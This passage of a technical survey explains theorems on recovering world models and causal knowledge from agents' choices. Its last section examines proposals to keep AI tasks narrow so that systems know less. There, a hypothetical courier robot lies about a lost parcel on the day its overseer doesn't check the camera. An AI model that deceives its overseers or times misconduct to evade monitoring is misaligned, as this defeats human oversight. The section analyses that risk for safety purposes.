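| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Longer goals reduced the error at first, but made little difference beyond a depth of about 50. We would expect this if the extraction method was by then recovering the agent's own model almost exactly. The remaining error would be in that model, and only more experience could reduce it.

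Whether an average error of 0.031 is good depends on which transitions the average includes. Richens and colleagues describe it as covering every combination of state, action and next state. For each state and action, the probabilities of the 20 next states sum to 1, so a table of zeros would have an average error of only 0.05. But the errors after 500 steps are too large for this kind of average, unless the extracted probabilities for a typical state and action added up to more than 2. The average may therefore cover only transitions that can occur. A table of zeros would then have an average error of at least 0.2, which would make 0.031 a much better result.

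The agents failed completely on some goals at every goal depth, however much experience they had, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about their models. The extraction still worked, and the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem, when agents became able to handle longer goals with an average failure rate of 0.04.

Long sequences can turn a small error in a model into an almost complete failure. Suppose an agent believes that a transition has probability 0.25 when the true value is 0.3, and it has to choose between 11 occurrences in a row and 50 non-occurrences in a row. It chooses the second because its model makes that more than twice as likely. The first is actually about 100 times as likely, so the agent's failure rate on this goal is 99%, although its model is wrong by only 0.05. This is one reason to doubt that a single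 failure rate for all goals is a realistic requirement, as Lu and colleagues also argue. Later work replaces it with weaker requirements.

Richens and colleagues built the agents in this experiment to learn a model and plan with it. The experiment therefore tests whether the method can extract a model from an agent's choices, not whether agents trained without a model develop one.

### What the policy encodes

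*General agents need world models*, a conference poster by Richens, Abel and colleagues, sums up their theorem as "Agents = World models". The proof shows only that anyone who knows the agent's policy can calculate an approximate model from it. The agent itself might never make that calculation, or any predictions.

Almost all the knowledge that the proof reveals is in the agent's first action. For example, an agent could pass every test in the proof using two lookup tables, one listing the right first action for each of the 100,000 goals and the other listing which way to go from each state to reach any other. This agent would never calculate a probability, but the first table would contain enough information to estimate all of them. Cifuentes points out that even the second table is unnecessary if the agent can move at random, because the goals have no deadline and the agent will eventually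 reach the right state by chance.

The theorem also doesn't show where in the agent this information is. Researchers who look for world models inside neural networks usually train a second program to read facts about the environment from the network's internal activity. It can be unclear whether the network already represented those facts or the second program worked them out. Richens and colleagues' method avoids this problem because it uses only the agent's choices, so it also works when the network's internals are secret. Since those choices depend on the internal activity, the information must be present there too, but it may be in a form that is hard to find.

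An agent that has a good model but plans badly may fail to meet the standard, and the method could then miss much of what the agent knows. Richens and colleagues describe a variant for agents that make good choices according to their own model, whether or not that model is correct. For these agents, the same procedure recovers what the agent believes about the environment, with the same bound on the error.

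## What follows when competence is average, random or patchy

The theorem of Richens and colleagues assumes that one failure rate δ covers every goal up to a given depth, including the hardest. Lu and colleagues study deterministic agents that choose each action from the goal and the current state alone. They prove that if such an agent is less than perfect, then for every δ below 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very long one, on which it does worse than δ allows. Several papers from 2026 examine what we can still infer from agents that are good only on average, that choose at random, or that are good at some things and bad at others.

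### How small shortfalls multiply

Suppose an agent's chance of achieving some goal is 1% below the best possible chance. Lu and colleagues construct a longer goal that requires the agent to achieve the first one many times, returning to its starting state in between. If the agent falls short by 1% each time, its chance of achieving the longer goal drops below half of the best possible after 69 repetitions and below a tenth after 230.

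The proof assumes that the agent does no better on each repetition than on the original goal alone. This isn't guaranteed, because an agent might behave differently when it receives the longer goal. A more basic problem is that agents that look only at the current state do the same thing every time they are in that state. Suppose the courier robot is at the customer's door, and its goal is to ring the bell now and later attempt a delivery from the same spot. Without a memory, it can't do both, so it always fails this goal, even though the goal has a depth of only 2 and a robot with a memory could always complete it.

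This objection doesn't refute the 2025 theorem, which allows agents to use their whole history and concerns a fixed depth. An agent that falls short by 1% per repetition still meets δ = 0.1 on goals with up to ten repetitions. The objection does count against the claim by Richens and colleagues that any δ below 1 allows an arbitrarily accurate model, because that claim holds δ fixed while the depth grows without limit.

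A memory doesn't help an agent that plans with a slightly wrong model. In the earlier choice between 11 occurrences and 50 non-occurrences, an error of 0.05 in one probability caused a failure rate of 99%, and longer goals would bring that rate closer to 100%. Only an agent with exactly the right probabilities could keep its failure rate under a fixed limit below 100% at every depth.

### Good on average

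*What Capable Agents Must Know* requires only a low average failure rate, and its agents may choose at random. It starts with a single choice between two alternatives. If w is the probability that the agent picks the worse one, its failure rate on that choice is

δ = w × (difference between the two chances) / (better chance).

In the either-or goals about repeated attempts, the two chances add up to 1. If the better one is ½ + m, the formula becomes

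δ = w × 4m/(1 + 2m).

An agent with a low failure rate must therefore choose correctly most of the time, except when the alternatives are almost equally likely. The table applies this to the earlier goals about ten attempts, each with a 0.3 chance of a return to the depot.

| Threshold k | Better alternative's chance | Failure rate if always wrong | Highest w if δ is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 97% | 0.10 |
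| 1 | 0.85 | 82% | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 38% | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 46% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 82% | 0.12 |

We estimate a transition probability P by adding up the agent's probabilities of choosing "more than k" over all thresholds k and, apart from a small correction, dividing by the number of attempts N. For a perfect agent, this again gives 3/10 in the example.

The proof limits the error by splitting the thresholds into two groups at a margin γ, which can be any number between 0 and ½. Where the better alternative's chance is below ½ + γ, the proof allows the agent to be wrong every time. Chebyshev's inequality shows that there are at most about 2t√(NP(1 − P)) such thresholds, where t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)). At every other threshold, w is at most the failure rate divided by c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ). Adding the two groups, dividing by N and averaging over all transitions gives

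average error ≤ 2t × average of √(P(1 − P)/N) + δ̄/c + a term of order 1/N,

where δ̄ is the average failure rate over all transitions and thresholds.

With δ̄ = 0.04 and the best choice of γ, the two main terms come to at most 0.28 for 50 attempts and 0.08 for 5,000. The bound never falls below δ̄, however long the goals are. This is reasonable because an agent with an average failure rate of 0.04 could be wrong about every goal for 4% of the transitions.

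An agent can also have a low average failure rate while knowing almost nothing about its environment. The average covers every combination of state, action and next state, and with 20 states the average transition probability is 1/20. For long goals, an agent that always chooses "at most k", as if no transition ever happened, is wrong at only about 5% of thresholds, so its average failure rate is about 0.05. An average failure rate is therefore informative only if it is well below one divided by the number of states. The paper's results for agents that see only part of the state guard against such constant policies, but this theorem does not.

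### Agents that choose at random

Cifuentes keeps the worst-case failure rate, δ, but lets the agent choose at random. δ must then be below ½, to rule out agents that flip coins. Such an agent has to favour the better alternative whenever its chance exceeds ½ by more than δ/(2(1 − δ)). For δ = 0.1, the threshold is a chance of 0.556, which covers every row of the table above.

The estimate comes from the last threshold at which the agent is at least as likely to choose "more than k" as "at most k". Cifuentes proves that its error is at most

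√(2P(1 − P)L/N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

For P = 0.5, 50 attempts and δ = 0.1, this is 0.121, compared with 0.075 from the original bound for deterministic agents.

A simpler argument often gives a better bound. Suppose an agent picks an alternative with chance A at least half the time, although the other has a higher chance B. If q is the probability that it picks A, the failure rate requires

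(1 − δ)B ≤ qA + (1 − q)B, so A ≥ (1 − δ/q)B ≥ (1 − 2δ)B.

A deterministic agent with failure rate 2δ has to satisfy the same inequality, so a random agent's most frequent choices are at least as informative as those of a deterministic agent with twice its failure rate. Putting 2δ into the original bound gives 0.079 in the same example. Cifuentes's formula is tighter when δ is close to ½. At δ = 0.49 it gives 0.27, while the original bound with 2δ gives 0.50.

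### Why two alternatives are enough

Cifuentes's faster rate, (log n)/n, comes from goals that offer just two sequences: r occurrences of a transition in a row, or s non-occurrences in a row. A perfect agent chooses the first if Pʳ is larger than (1 − P)ˢ, which is true exactly when

ln(1 − P)/ln P > r/s.

If P is at most ½, we can find this ratio to within 1/N by setting s to N and varying r from 0 to N. For a larger P, we can swap occurrences and non-occurrences. Near P = 0.5, a small change in P changes the ratio by almost six times as much, so the agent's choices determine P to within about 0.17/N, or 0.0035 for N = 50.

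The logarithm in the general rate comes from rare transitions, where the ratio is less sensitive to P. If a perfect agent prefers N non-occurrences to a single occurrence, we learn only that P is below roughly (ln N)/N, and Cifuentes's method estimates P as zero.

The theorem requires a deterministic agent with δ below ½. The goals have depths up to 2N + 1 for a perfect agent and 6N + 1 for an imperfect one. By the doubling argument, the same rate holds for random agents with δ below ¼. Competence at goals with two alternatives is a much weaker requirement than competence at all goals, because the number of two-alternative goals grows exponentially with depth while the number of all goals grows doubly exponentially. The proof uses even fewer goals, in proportion to N for each transition.

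### Certifying one transition at a time

Lu and colleagues give up on a guarantee for the whole environment and ask what good performance on goals about one transition reveals about that transition. Their goals specify an exact number of occurrences. For example, the robot might have to choose between exactly r returns to the depot in N attempts and exactly r + 1. These are equally likely if P = (r + 1)/(N + 1). As r increases, a perfect agent switches from the higher number to the lower one, and the switch places P between two neighbouring multiples of 1/(N + 1). The estimate P̂ is the midpoint. If the agent's failure rate on these goals is δ, and δ is below ½, then

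|P̂ − P| ≤ 1/(2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

For 100 attempts and P = 0.5, the bound is 0.037 at δ = 0.1 and 0.008 at δ = 0.01. The table compares it with the original bound for the same number of attempts.

| Attempts | Exact counts, δ = 0.1 | Original, δ = 0.1 | Exact counts, δ = 0.01 | Original, δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.037 | 0.053 | 0.008 | 0.050 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.017 | 0.003 | 0.016 |
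| 10,000 | 0.031 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.005 |

The new bound is much better for reliable agents and moderately long goals. At δ = 0.1, the original bound is better beyond about 250 attempts, because the second term of the new bound doesn't shrink as goals get longer. With exact counts, neighbouring alternatives have similar chances, so at P = 0.5 an agent with δ = 0.1 can choose either one as long as r is between about 47% and 53% of N. This range barely changes for long goals. With "at most k" and "more than k", the same gap between k/N and P makes the two chances more unequal as N grows, so long goals leave less room for mistakes.

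Lu and colleagues certify a transition by checking whether its true probability is consistent with all the agent's choices, given δ. They must already know that probability, from a simulator or plenty of recorded data, so the method can audit what an agent knows but can't discover an unknown environment. It also checks only the agent's first action on each goal, so it doesn't confirm that the agent can carry out the attempts that follow.

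Lu and colleagues used a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained each agent on 4,000 random steps, or about 40 for each state-action pair, and tested transitions with probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95.

| Attempts | Certified at δ = 0.1 | Certified at δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 46% | 26% |
| 100 | 29% | 7% |
| 400 | 25% | 3% |

We would expect these low rates because, after 40 observations, an estimated probability is typically off by several hundredths, which is too much for most transitions to pass the stricter test.

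Another test used a maze with 625 cells. With a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent consistently took near-optimal routes to fetch the key and open the door. With a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, it often got stuck in loops. The agent planned with its own learned model, so the test shows that certification found places where that model was good enough for planning.

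The results for an environment based on Atari games are harder to interpret. At δ = 0.01, the reported mean error rises from 0.028 for 10 attempts to 0.053 for 100. The theorem limits the error on certified transitions to at most 0.008 at 100 attempts, so the reported figures can't be measuring that error.

### What failed goals suggest about the environment

If we wrongly assume that an agent is competent, its mistakes can lead us to a false model of its environment. Suppose the robot wants the parcel to be with the neighbour at the next step. Attempting a delivery achieves this with probability 0.2, and ringing the neighbour's bell achieves it with probability 0.7. The robot mistakenly attempts a delivery. An observer who believes that the robot's failure rate is at most 0.1 must conclude that attempting a delivery is at least 0.9 times as likely to work as ringing. The most accurate model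 that fits this conclusion gives attempting a delivery a probability of about 0.426 and ringing about 0.474, so each is wrong by about 0.226.

Lu and colleagues prove a general version. Let V be the best possible chance of achieving a goal that takes n steps, and suppose the agent falls short of it by more than a share γ, where γ is greater than δ. Any model in which the same behaviour would meet the failure rate δ must then be wrong about some state and action by a total variation distance of more than

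(γ − δ)V / ((2 − δ)n).

In the example, γ is about 0.714, V is 0.7 and n is 1, which again gives 0.226. The minimum error shrinks as n grows, because a small error at each of many steps can explain the same failure.

Their theorem also states that such a model always exists, but the proof doesn't establish this. If the goal is to ring the bell now and the robot does something else, it fails whatever the transition probabilities are, so no model can make its behaviour look competent. When a model does exist, we can't tell from the choices alone whether the agent made a mistake or the environment matches the model, so Lu and colleagues check the choices against known probabilities.

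### Models of what an agent can reliably do

*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) limits the model to actions that reliably have their intended effect. In the paper, an affordance is a state paired with such an action. For a robot arm, picking up a block is an affordance if the block is within reach and has nothing on top of it. An action can also be a whole manoeuvre, such as picking up a block and placing it elsewhere.

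Their theorem lets a deterministic agent do badly on a small share η of tasks of depth up to n. On the rest, its chance of success must be within ζ of the best possible chance. The error for each afforded action then exceeds

½√((1 + ζ)/(n(1 − ζ))) + ε

with probability at most ρⁿᵋ/(1 − ρ), where ρ = 2√(η(1 − η)) and ε is any positive number. For n = 100, ζ = 0.1 and η = 0.05, there is at most a 3% chance of an error above about 0.105. The theorem places no limit on errors about other actions.

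The proof assumes that failures on different tasks are independent. This is a strong assumption, since an agent with a false belief about one transition is likely to fail on many of the tasks that involve it.

A partial model can also greatly reduce the computation needed for planning. An agent with 20 actions to choose from at each of five steps has 3.2 million possible plans, but only 1,024 if it considers just four actions at each step. The necessary action may not be among those four, so Khetarpal and colleagues also describe a search that occasionally tries the others.

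One experiment tested partial models on a simulated robot arm that had to move blocks close together. A large language model predicted the result of each action. The full-model planner could consider any action, while the partial-model planner considered only those the language model had first listed as possible. With three blocks, the full-model planner found no rewarding plan within its limit of four simulations and never finished the task within ten steps. The partial-model planner needed 2.75 simulations on average and finished in five steps. With a perfect list of possible actions it finished in two, so errors in the language model's list added steps.

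The partial model also did better with more blocks. The table shows the average reward over four runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Blocks | Full model | Partial model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.79 (0.25) | 1.56 (0.45) |
| 7 | −0.84 (0.11) | 0.21 (0.62) |

The same language model made the predictions in both versions, so the experiment shows the benefit of ignoring impossible actions. It doesn't test the theorem, which would require extracting transition probabilities from the agent's choices and checking whether they are more accurate for afforded actions.

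### An admissible set that shrinks unevenly

Competence at some goals narrows the admissible set only for the transitions those goals depend on. Suppose the courier robot passes Lu and colleagues' test for all three outcomes of a delivery attempt, with 100 attempts and δ = 0.01. The probability of each outcome is then known to within 0.008. If the robot has shown no competence at goals that involve the neighbour's bell, the three probabilities for ringing it can still take any values that sum to 1. Each action has two free probabilities, so the admissible set has four dimensions. It is now very thin in two of them and as wide as before in the other two. A worst-case failure rate for all goals would reflect only the robot's ignorance about the bell, while an average would combine the two actions without showing which one the robot understands.

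## What stays undetermined when every task is demanded

In the last example, the admissible set stayed wide because the robot had shown no skill with the neighbour's bell, and more tasks would have narrowed it. But some questions about an environment can stay open even if an agent is good at every goal we could give it there. These questions concern states the agent can't see, the direction of cause and effect within a single moment, and what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

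### Goals about states the agent can't see

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent always sees which state it is in, and they leave open what it would have to learn if it didn't. Cifuentes proves that we can still recover the transition probabilities in that case, with the same error bound as for agents that choose at random, provided the goals are about the true states.

Suppose the courier robot is blind, so it receives the same signal whatever happens and may achieve a goal without ever finding out. We offer it the earlier choice between the horn (at most k returns to the depot in ten attempts) and the lights (more than k). These goals have no deadline, so after its first action the robot can move at random until it has made all ten attempts, and no other policy would improve the odds. If it chooses the first action well, that choice reveals the probability of a return just as a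 sighted robot's would.

Random movement also helps when two states look the same but require different actions. In one of Cifuentes's examples, such states prevent a deterministic agent without memory from ever reaching its goal, while an agent that moves at random reaches it with probability 1.

Cifuentes points out that the theorem might fail if agents also had to be fast. The blind robot couldn't have learned the odds from its own experience, since it never sees where a parcel goes. Someone who can see this would have to supply the odds or score the robot's attempts during training.

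The result no longer holds if goals are about observations instead. When every state looks the same, whether the robot achieves such a goal depends only on its own actions. The best policy is then the same for all transition probabilities, so even perfect behaviour doesn't rule out any models. Most environments lie between these extremes, and Cifuentes leaves open which probabilities we could recover in them.

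### What the agent must remember

*What Capable Agents Must Know* shows what good performance requires when the agent is judged on its observations. In the paper, the agent bets on whether a given sequence of actions will be followed by an observation from a given set. It can base each bet only on what it remembers of its past observations and actions.

Suppose the robot is at a closed door and can bet on whether the customer will answer the bell. The chance of an answer is 0.8 if the robot saw the customer arrive earlier, and 0.2 if it saw the customer leave. A robot that has forgotten which it saw must bet the same way in both cases. In one of them, its chance of winning is 0.2 instead of 0.8, a failure rate of 75% relative to the best bet. Its average failure rate over the two cases is 37.5%, the same as if it bet at random.

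In general, if the chance is at least γ above ½ after one history and at least γ below ½ after the other, an agent that confuses the two has an average failure rate of at least 2γ/(1 + 2γ). Suppose we test an agent on many pairs of histories, each with a bet that separates the two histories as clearly as in the example. If the agent's average failure rate is 0.05, it can confuse at most about 13% of the pairs.

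To measure the chances themselves, we again need bets against lotteries. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average failure rate of δ̄, the average squared error of the probabilities we infer is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries, the root-mean-square error is therefore at most 0.05 if the agent is perfect and at most 0.15 if δ̄ is 0.01.

We recover predictions about observations this way, but different hidden states can lead to the same predictions. For example, one customer might put on or take off headphones at random at every step, with equal probability, and answer the bell only when they are off. Another might have no headphones and ignore each ring with probability 0.5. Either way, each ring has a 0.5 chance of an answer, whatever happened before. No goal about observations could distinguish the two customers, so a robot has no reason to keep track of headphones.

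With further assumptions, we can also recover how each new action and observation changes the predictions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* proves this for environments where the probabilities of a finite list of future events determine the probabilities of all other future events by linear formulas. This gives a complete model of what the agent will see, but it doesn't determine what the hidden states are.

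### Cause and effect within one moment

Even if the agent sees everything, the transition probabilities may not show which parts of the state influence which. Richens and colleagues give the example of a state with two variables, X and Y, where X influences Y at the same moment. Almost any transition probabilities are compatible with either X influencing Y or Y influencing X.

Suppose the state records whether the customer is at home and whether the dog is in the house. At every step, whatever the robot does, the next state has these probabilities:

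| | Dog in | Dog out |
|---|---|---|
| Customer at home | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Customer out | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Two explanations give exactly the same table. The customer may influence the dog, because the customer is at home half the time and the dog usually goes wherever the customer goes. Or the dog may influence the customer, because a relative borrows the dog half the time and the customer usually stays in to look after it when it is there.

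An agent's chance of achieving a goal depends only on its policy and the transition probabilities. A given policy is therefore equally likely to achieve a goal under both explanations, so no goal in this environment, however long or complicated, can distinguish them.

The robot could separate them if one of its actions affected the dog. If it could take the dog out, the transition probabilities for that action would show whether the customer then leaves too. Observing more often could also help. If the customer takes ten minutes to react to the dog and the robot looks every minute, the influence appears as a transition from one state to the next. The ambiguity remains only for influences that are faster than the agent's time step and that its actions don't reveal.

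### A change that separates the explanations

Suppose the dog spends a week in a kennel. If the customer influences the dog, the customer is still at home half the time. If the dog influences the customer, the customer is at home only 20% of the time. Let an attempted delivery be worth 10 if the customer is at home and 0 otherwise, and let waiting be worth 4.

| Explanation | Chance customer is at home | Value of attempting | Best choice |
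|---|---|---|---|
| Customer influences dog | 0.5 | 5 | Attempt |
| Dog influences customer | 0.2 | 2 | Wait |

To choose well during the kennel week, a robot needs to know which explanation is right. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent that copes with enough such changes must have learned how the variables influence each other.

They describe the environment by a diagram, with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences, and by the probabilities of each variable's values given its direct causes. The agent sees some or none of the variables and makes a single decision, which doesn't affect any of them. The agent's payoff depends on the decision and on some of the variables. The robot's choice fits this description if we treat an attempt as a one-off bet on whether the customer is at home.

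The agent has to cope with every "local intervention", a change that replaces a variable's value with a function of that value alone. The change can fix the value, as the kennel does, swap two values, or add a constant to a number. Because it doesn't depend on other variables, we can describe it without knowing where the arrows go. The agent also has to cope with mixtures of these changes, such as a 70% chance that the dog goes to the kennel, and with losing some of its observations. It knows which change has occurred but can't practise in the new conditions. After every change, its expected payoff must be within a fixed amount, the regret bound, of the best possible. We know the payoff function, and it stays the same.

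By the theorem, an agent's policies determine all the arrows and probabilities among the variables that affect the payoff, directly or indirectly, if its regret is zero. This holds for almost all environments in which the best policy depends on the probabilities. The exceptions are finely balanced cases. For example, if a variable changes how much the payoff varies but not its average, an agent that maximizes only the average payoff can ignore it.

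### How choices reveal causes

The proof works by finding the point where the agent's choice switches, as in the bets against a lottery. Suppose we want to know h, the chance that the customer is at home when the dog is in the kennel. If the robot attempts the delivery when we tell it the dog is in the kennel, we look for a second change that would make it wait. Sending the customer away works, because an attempt is then worth 0 and waiting is still worth 4.

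Next we mix the two changes, sending the dog to the kennel with probability q and otherwise sending the customer away. An attempt is worth 10qh, so a perfect robot starts attempting deliveries when q reaches 0.4/h. If it starts at q = 0.8, h must be 0.5. The second change replaces the lottery here, because we know exactly what each choice is worth after it.

We can then repeat the procedure for a week when the dog never leaves the house. If the customer influences the dog, h is 0.5 again. If the dog influences the customer, h is 0.8 instead of the 0.2 for the kennel week. So if h differs between the two weeks, the dog influences the customer.

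For longer chains of causes, we work backwards from the payoff. Once we know how the customer's presence depends on the dog, we can calculate how a change in the dog's location affects the payoff. We can then use the robot's choices to measure what influences the dog, and so on.

The method finds only what affects the payoff. The customer may influence the dog, but the dog's whereabouts don't affect the value of an attempt, so the robot doesn't need to know about that influence. But if the robot can see the dog and uses it as a clue to whether the customer is at home, it has to know how reliable the clue is after each change.

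With a positive regret bound, the robot can switch too early or too late. At a bound of 0.2, it could switch anywhere between q = 0.76 and q = 0.84, which would put our estimate of h between about 0.476 and 0.526. Halving the bound roughly halves this range. Richens and Everitt prove in general that the error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. We can therefore miss weak influences. If the dog changed the chance that the customer is at home only from 0.49 to 0.51, this robot's choices might not show it.

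The converse has also been proved. An agent with an accurate causal model can find a good policy after any of these changes and for any payoff that depends on the same variables. If the model is slightly wrong, regret grows in proportion to the error.

### Why new environments demand more than new goals

An agent needs only the transition probabilities to achieve new goals in a fixed environment. If the environment changes, the agent also has to know which of those probabilities would change and how. The two explanations for the dog give the same transition probabilities but different effects for the kennel.

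The robot could not learn which explanation is right from any amount of data from the unaltered environment. Richens and Everitt conclude that training for this kind of robustness includes a hidden problem of causal discovery. To solve it, an agent needs data from altered environments or some further assumption about how causes work. Even partial data can be enough. Here, a record of how often customers are at home when their dogs are in kennels would show which explanation is right, without any information about deliveries.

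Richens and colleagues go further and say that adapting to new environments requires "strictly more knowledge" than achieving new goals. This is true only if every variable affects the payoff. A courier robot with a single payoff for deliveries can cope with every change without knowing anything about the colour of the billboard across the street. A robot with goals about the billboard has to know how it changes colour, so each robot knows something the other doesn't.

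The 2024 theorem also has a very strong premise, that the agent can cope with changes to every variable, including ones it can't see. A delivery company might care about holidays and kennels but not about a world where every customer is out exactly when they would normally be in. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have some causal knowledge but not a complete model, though their theorem doesn't determine how much it would have.

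### Agents that act on their environment or don't know what changed

The claim that new environments demand more than new goals do originally combined theorems about different settings. The theorem about goals allowed long sequences of actions, while the one about environments covered only single decisions that don't affect the environment. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, closed much of this gap by proving that agents able to adapt to changes in their environment must have learned a causal model even if their actions affect it, as when a factory robot moves around and transforms products. They also give an algorithm that extracts the model and can use causal facts we already know. The algorithm relies on optimal policies, which real agents rarely have.

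In these theorems the agent is still told what has changed. Richens and Everitt argue that this only strengthens their conclusion, because an agent that copes without being told could also cope if it were told, by ignoring the information. The argument is valid, but it applies only if some agent can meet the regret bound without being told. An agent that has to find out about a change first will usually lose some payoff while doing so, and if this loss exceeds the bound, no such agent exists.

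*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* studies agents that have to find out for themselves which environment they are in. Suppose two environments require different actions in the same state, and every near-optimal policy passes through that state. An agent that is close enough to optimal in both environments must usually reach that state with different memories in each, because with the same memory it would choose the same way. The paper also proves that we can decode the transition probabilities from an agent's memory if the memory is good enough to predict the value of every action for a rich set of one-step goals. This second result assumes most of what it concludes, since those values are expected values under the transition probabilities.

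The paper's experiment uses a corridor that leads to a fork. In some episodes the "up" and "down" controls are swapped, and the agent has to discover this by trying them. A network without memory reached the correct end in only 19% of episodes, while networks with memory did so in 75% to 88%. When a network with memory first reached the fork, the researchers could not tell from its internal activity whether the controls were swapped. After it had entered one arm and come back, the researchers could tell at least 97% of the time.

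This illustrates the idea but doesn't test the theorem. The theorem compares an agent with the best policy for each version of the controls, and that policy goes the right way at once. No agent can know the controls on its first visit to the fork, so none can come close enough to that policy's performance for the theorem to apply.

*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes how an agent could plan in this situation. The agent keeps a probability for every combination of a state and a possible change, and updates these probabilities as it gains experience. The paper proves that the value of a finite-horizon plan then has the same mathematical form as in ordinary problems with hidden states, so the agent can use existing planning methods. This shows that a causal model and a record of which changes are likely are enough to plan this way, but it doesn't show that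 every successful agent must have them.

### What would have happened otherwise

Suppose the customer's house has a front bell and a back bell, and ringing either one has a 0.5 chance of getting an answer. The robot rings the front bell and nobody answers. Would the customer have answered the back bell?

The transition probabilities don't determine the answer. *What Capable Agents Must Know* proves this using an example with two actions and a hidden coin flip. With the bells, the coin might determine whether the customer is awake, and an awake customer hears both bells. Or it might determine which room the customer is in, and the customer hears only the bell nearest that room.

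| Hidden circumstance | Front bell | Back bell |
|---|---|---|
| Awake (0.5) | Answer | Answer |
| Asleep (0.5) | No answer | No answer |
| | | |
| In the front room (0.5) | Answer | No answer |
| In the back room (0.5) | No answer | Answer |

Under both explanations, each bell gets an answer half the time. But if nobody answered the front bell, the back bell would certainly have failed under the first explanation and worked under the second.

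The robot can't find out by trying the back bell next, because in this example a new coin flip decides the customer's situation at every step. (If the situation lasted longer, it would be a hidden state that the robot could learn about from repeated rings.) Goals can't separate the explanations either, because they depend only on what the robot does and what follows, not on what would have followed from an action it didn't take. The robot doesn't need the answer if it only has to choose well from now on, but someone would need it to know whether the choice of bell was to blame for a failed delivery.

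The transition probabilities can still narrow the possibilities. Suppose the front bell gets an answer half the time and the back bell 90% of the time. The back bell then fails in only 10% of cases. Even if the front bell also fails in all of those, they make up only a fifth of its failures, so the back bell would have worked in at least four fifths of the cases where the front bell failed. If nothing in the environment is random, each action has only one possible result, so the transition probabilities determine what another action would have done.

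Coping with altered environments doesn't in general settle which explanation is right. The causal models in Richens and Everitt's theorem give the probabilities that follow from a change, and both explanations give the same probabilities for each bell. They would differ if we could also fix the hidden circumstance, which here is the result of the coin flip. Suppose we could, and the robot had to choose well whenever we told it the result. Both bells would then be equally good under the first explanation, while under the second one bell would always work and the other would always fail, so the robot's choices could reveal which explanation was right. The 2024 theorem does require agents to cope with changes to variables they can't see. But if those variables still leave some of the outcome to chance, the same question arises about whatever produces the remaining chance.

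## Proposals to keep an AI system's tasks narrow so that it knows less

An agent with few tasks can plan well with a model that is wrong about most of its environment. Several writers on AI safety therefore hope that developers can choose a system's tasks carefully enough to get useful work from it without giving it the knowledge that would make it dangerous.

### The argument

The argument rests on three premises:

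1. Some of the worst things an AI system could do, such as deceiving its overseers or manipulating a government, succeed only if the system has accurate knowledge of people, institutions or the overseers themselves.
2. Some useful tasks don't require that knowledge.
3. A system that has only such tasks won't acquire the knowledge anyway.

Suppose the courier robot has lost a parcel and could falsely report a delivery. The dispatcher checks the doorbell camera every day except Sunday. A robot that knows this can wait until Sunday to lie, but one that doesn't know and picks a day at random will be caught six times out of seven. Deliveries don't depend on when she checks the camera, so a model can predict every delivery correctly even if it is wrong about her habits.

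The ignorant robot might still lie, and its lie would work one time in seven. Ignorance makes such plans less likely to succeed, but it doesn't stop the robot from trying them. It also doesn't protect against harms that require little knowledge of people, such as releasing a toxic chemical.

The theory of value equivalence and the theorem about myopic agents, which look only one step ahead, both support the second premise, but neither supports the third. The true model always meets the tasks' requirements if the system can represent it, so a system may learn more than its tasks require, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

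### Tasks, planning horizons and training data

Developers who want to limit a system's knowledge can restrict its tasks, so that fewer of its values and choices depend on that knowledge. They can also shorten its planning horizon, which makes knowledge of distant consequences unnecessary and removes the reward for long plans. But a task with a short horizon can still require a lot of knowledge. For example, a system that predicts a person's next reply looks only one step ahead, but it needs a good model of that person to predict well. The theorem about myopic agents doesn't apply to this case, because it covers agents that only have to choose the best action.

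Restricting the training data makes knowledge unavailable rather than unnecessary. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that information missing from a system's inputs, in both training and use, will also be missing from its outputs. The system can fill some gaps by inference, but nobody could work out the text of a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics.

An earlier report, *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015), builds a detailed proposal on this idea. Developers would first use an advanced AI to produce the smallest system (the one with the minimum description length, or MDL) that can still learn any subject. Facts such as vocabulary take up space and are easy to teach later, so the smallest learner should leave them out. Developers would then teach each copy only what it needs for one speciality, such as proving theorems or designing hypersonic aircraft.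 After each task they could restore a saved version, so that the system doesn't accumulate information from its tasks.

Drexler makes the most direct claim in this literature that limiting a system's knowledge limits its danger. But his proposal relies on control over the data, and it doesn't assume that narrow tasks are enough. He concedes that it may be extremely hard to judge what a system could infer from informal knowledge about the world. A more capable learner can infer more from the same data, so a limit that worked for one system might fail for a more capable one. Developers might also create a risky system by combining safe specialists.

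### Narrow tasks as a limit on action

Other proposals restrict tasks mainly to limit what a system does. Arbital, a website for which the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote extensively, has an article called *Task-directed AGI* about a system that carries out people's orders, each of which it can complete with limited effort and resources. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) The alternative is a "Sovereign", which pursues long-term goals on its own.

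A task-directed system can ask its users questions while it works, and its task comes to an end. Its developers also have less to specify. Describing a cure for cancer that doesn't harm patients is hard, but probably easier than describing everything people value. But an obedient system may tempt its users to misuse it.

An AI system with limited tasks doesn't need to be as powerful as possible, so its developers could in principle give it only the abilities those tasks require. They would still have to find a way to do so. Arbital doesn't claim that limiting a system's tasks automatically limits its power, let alone its knowledge.

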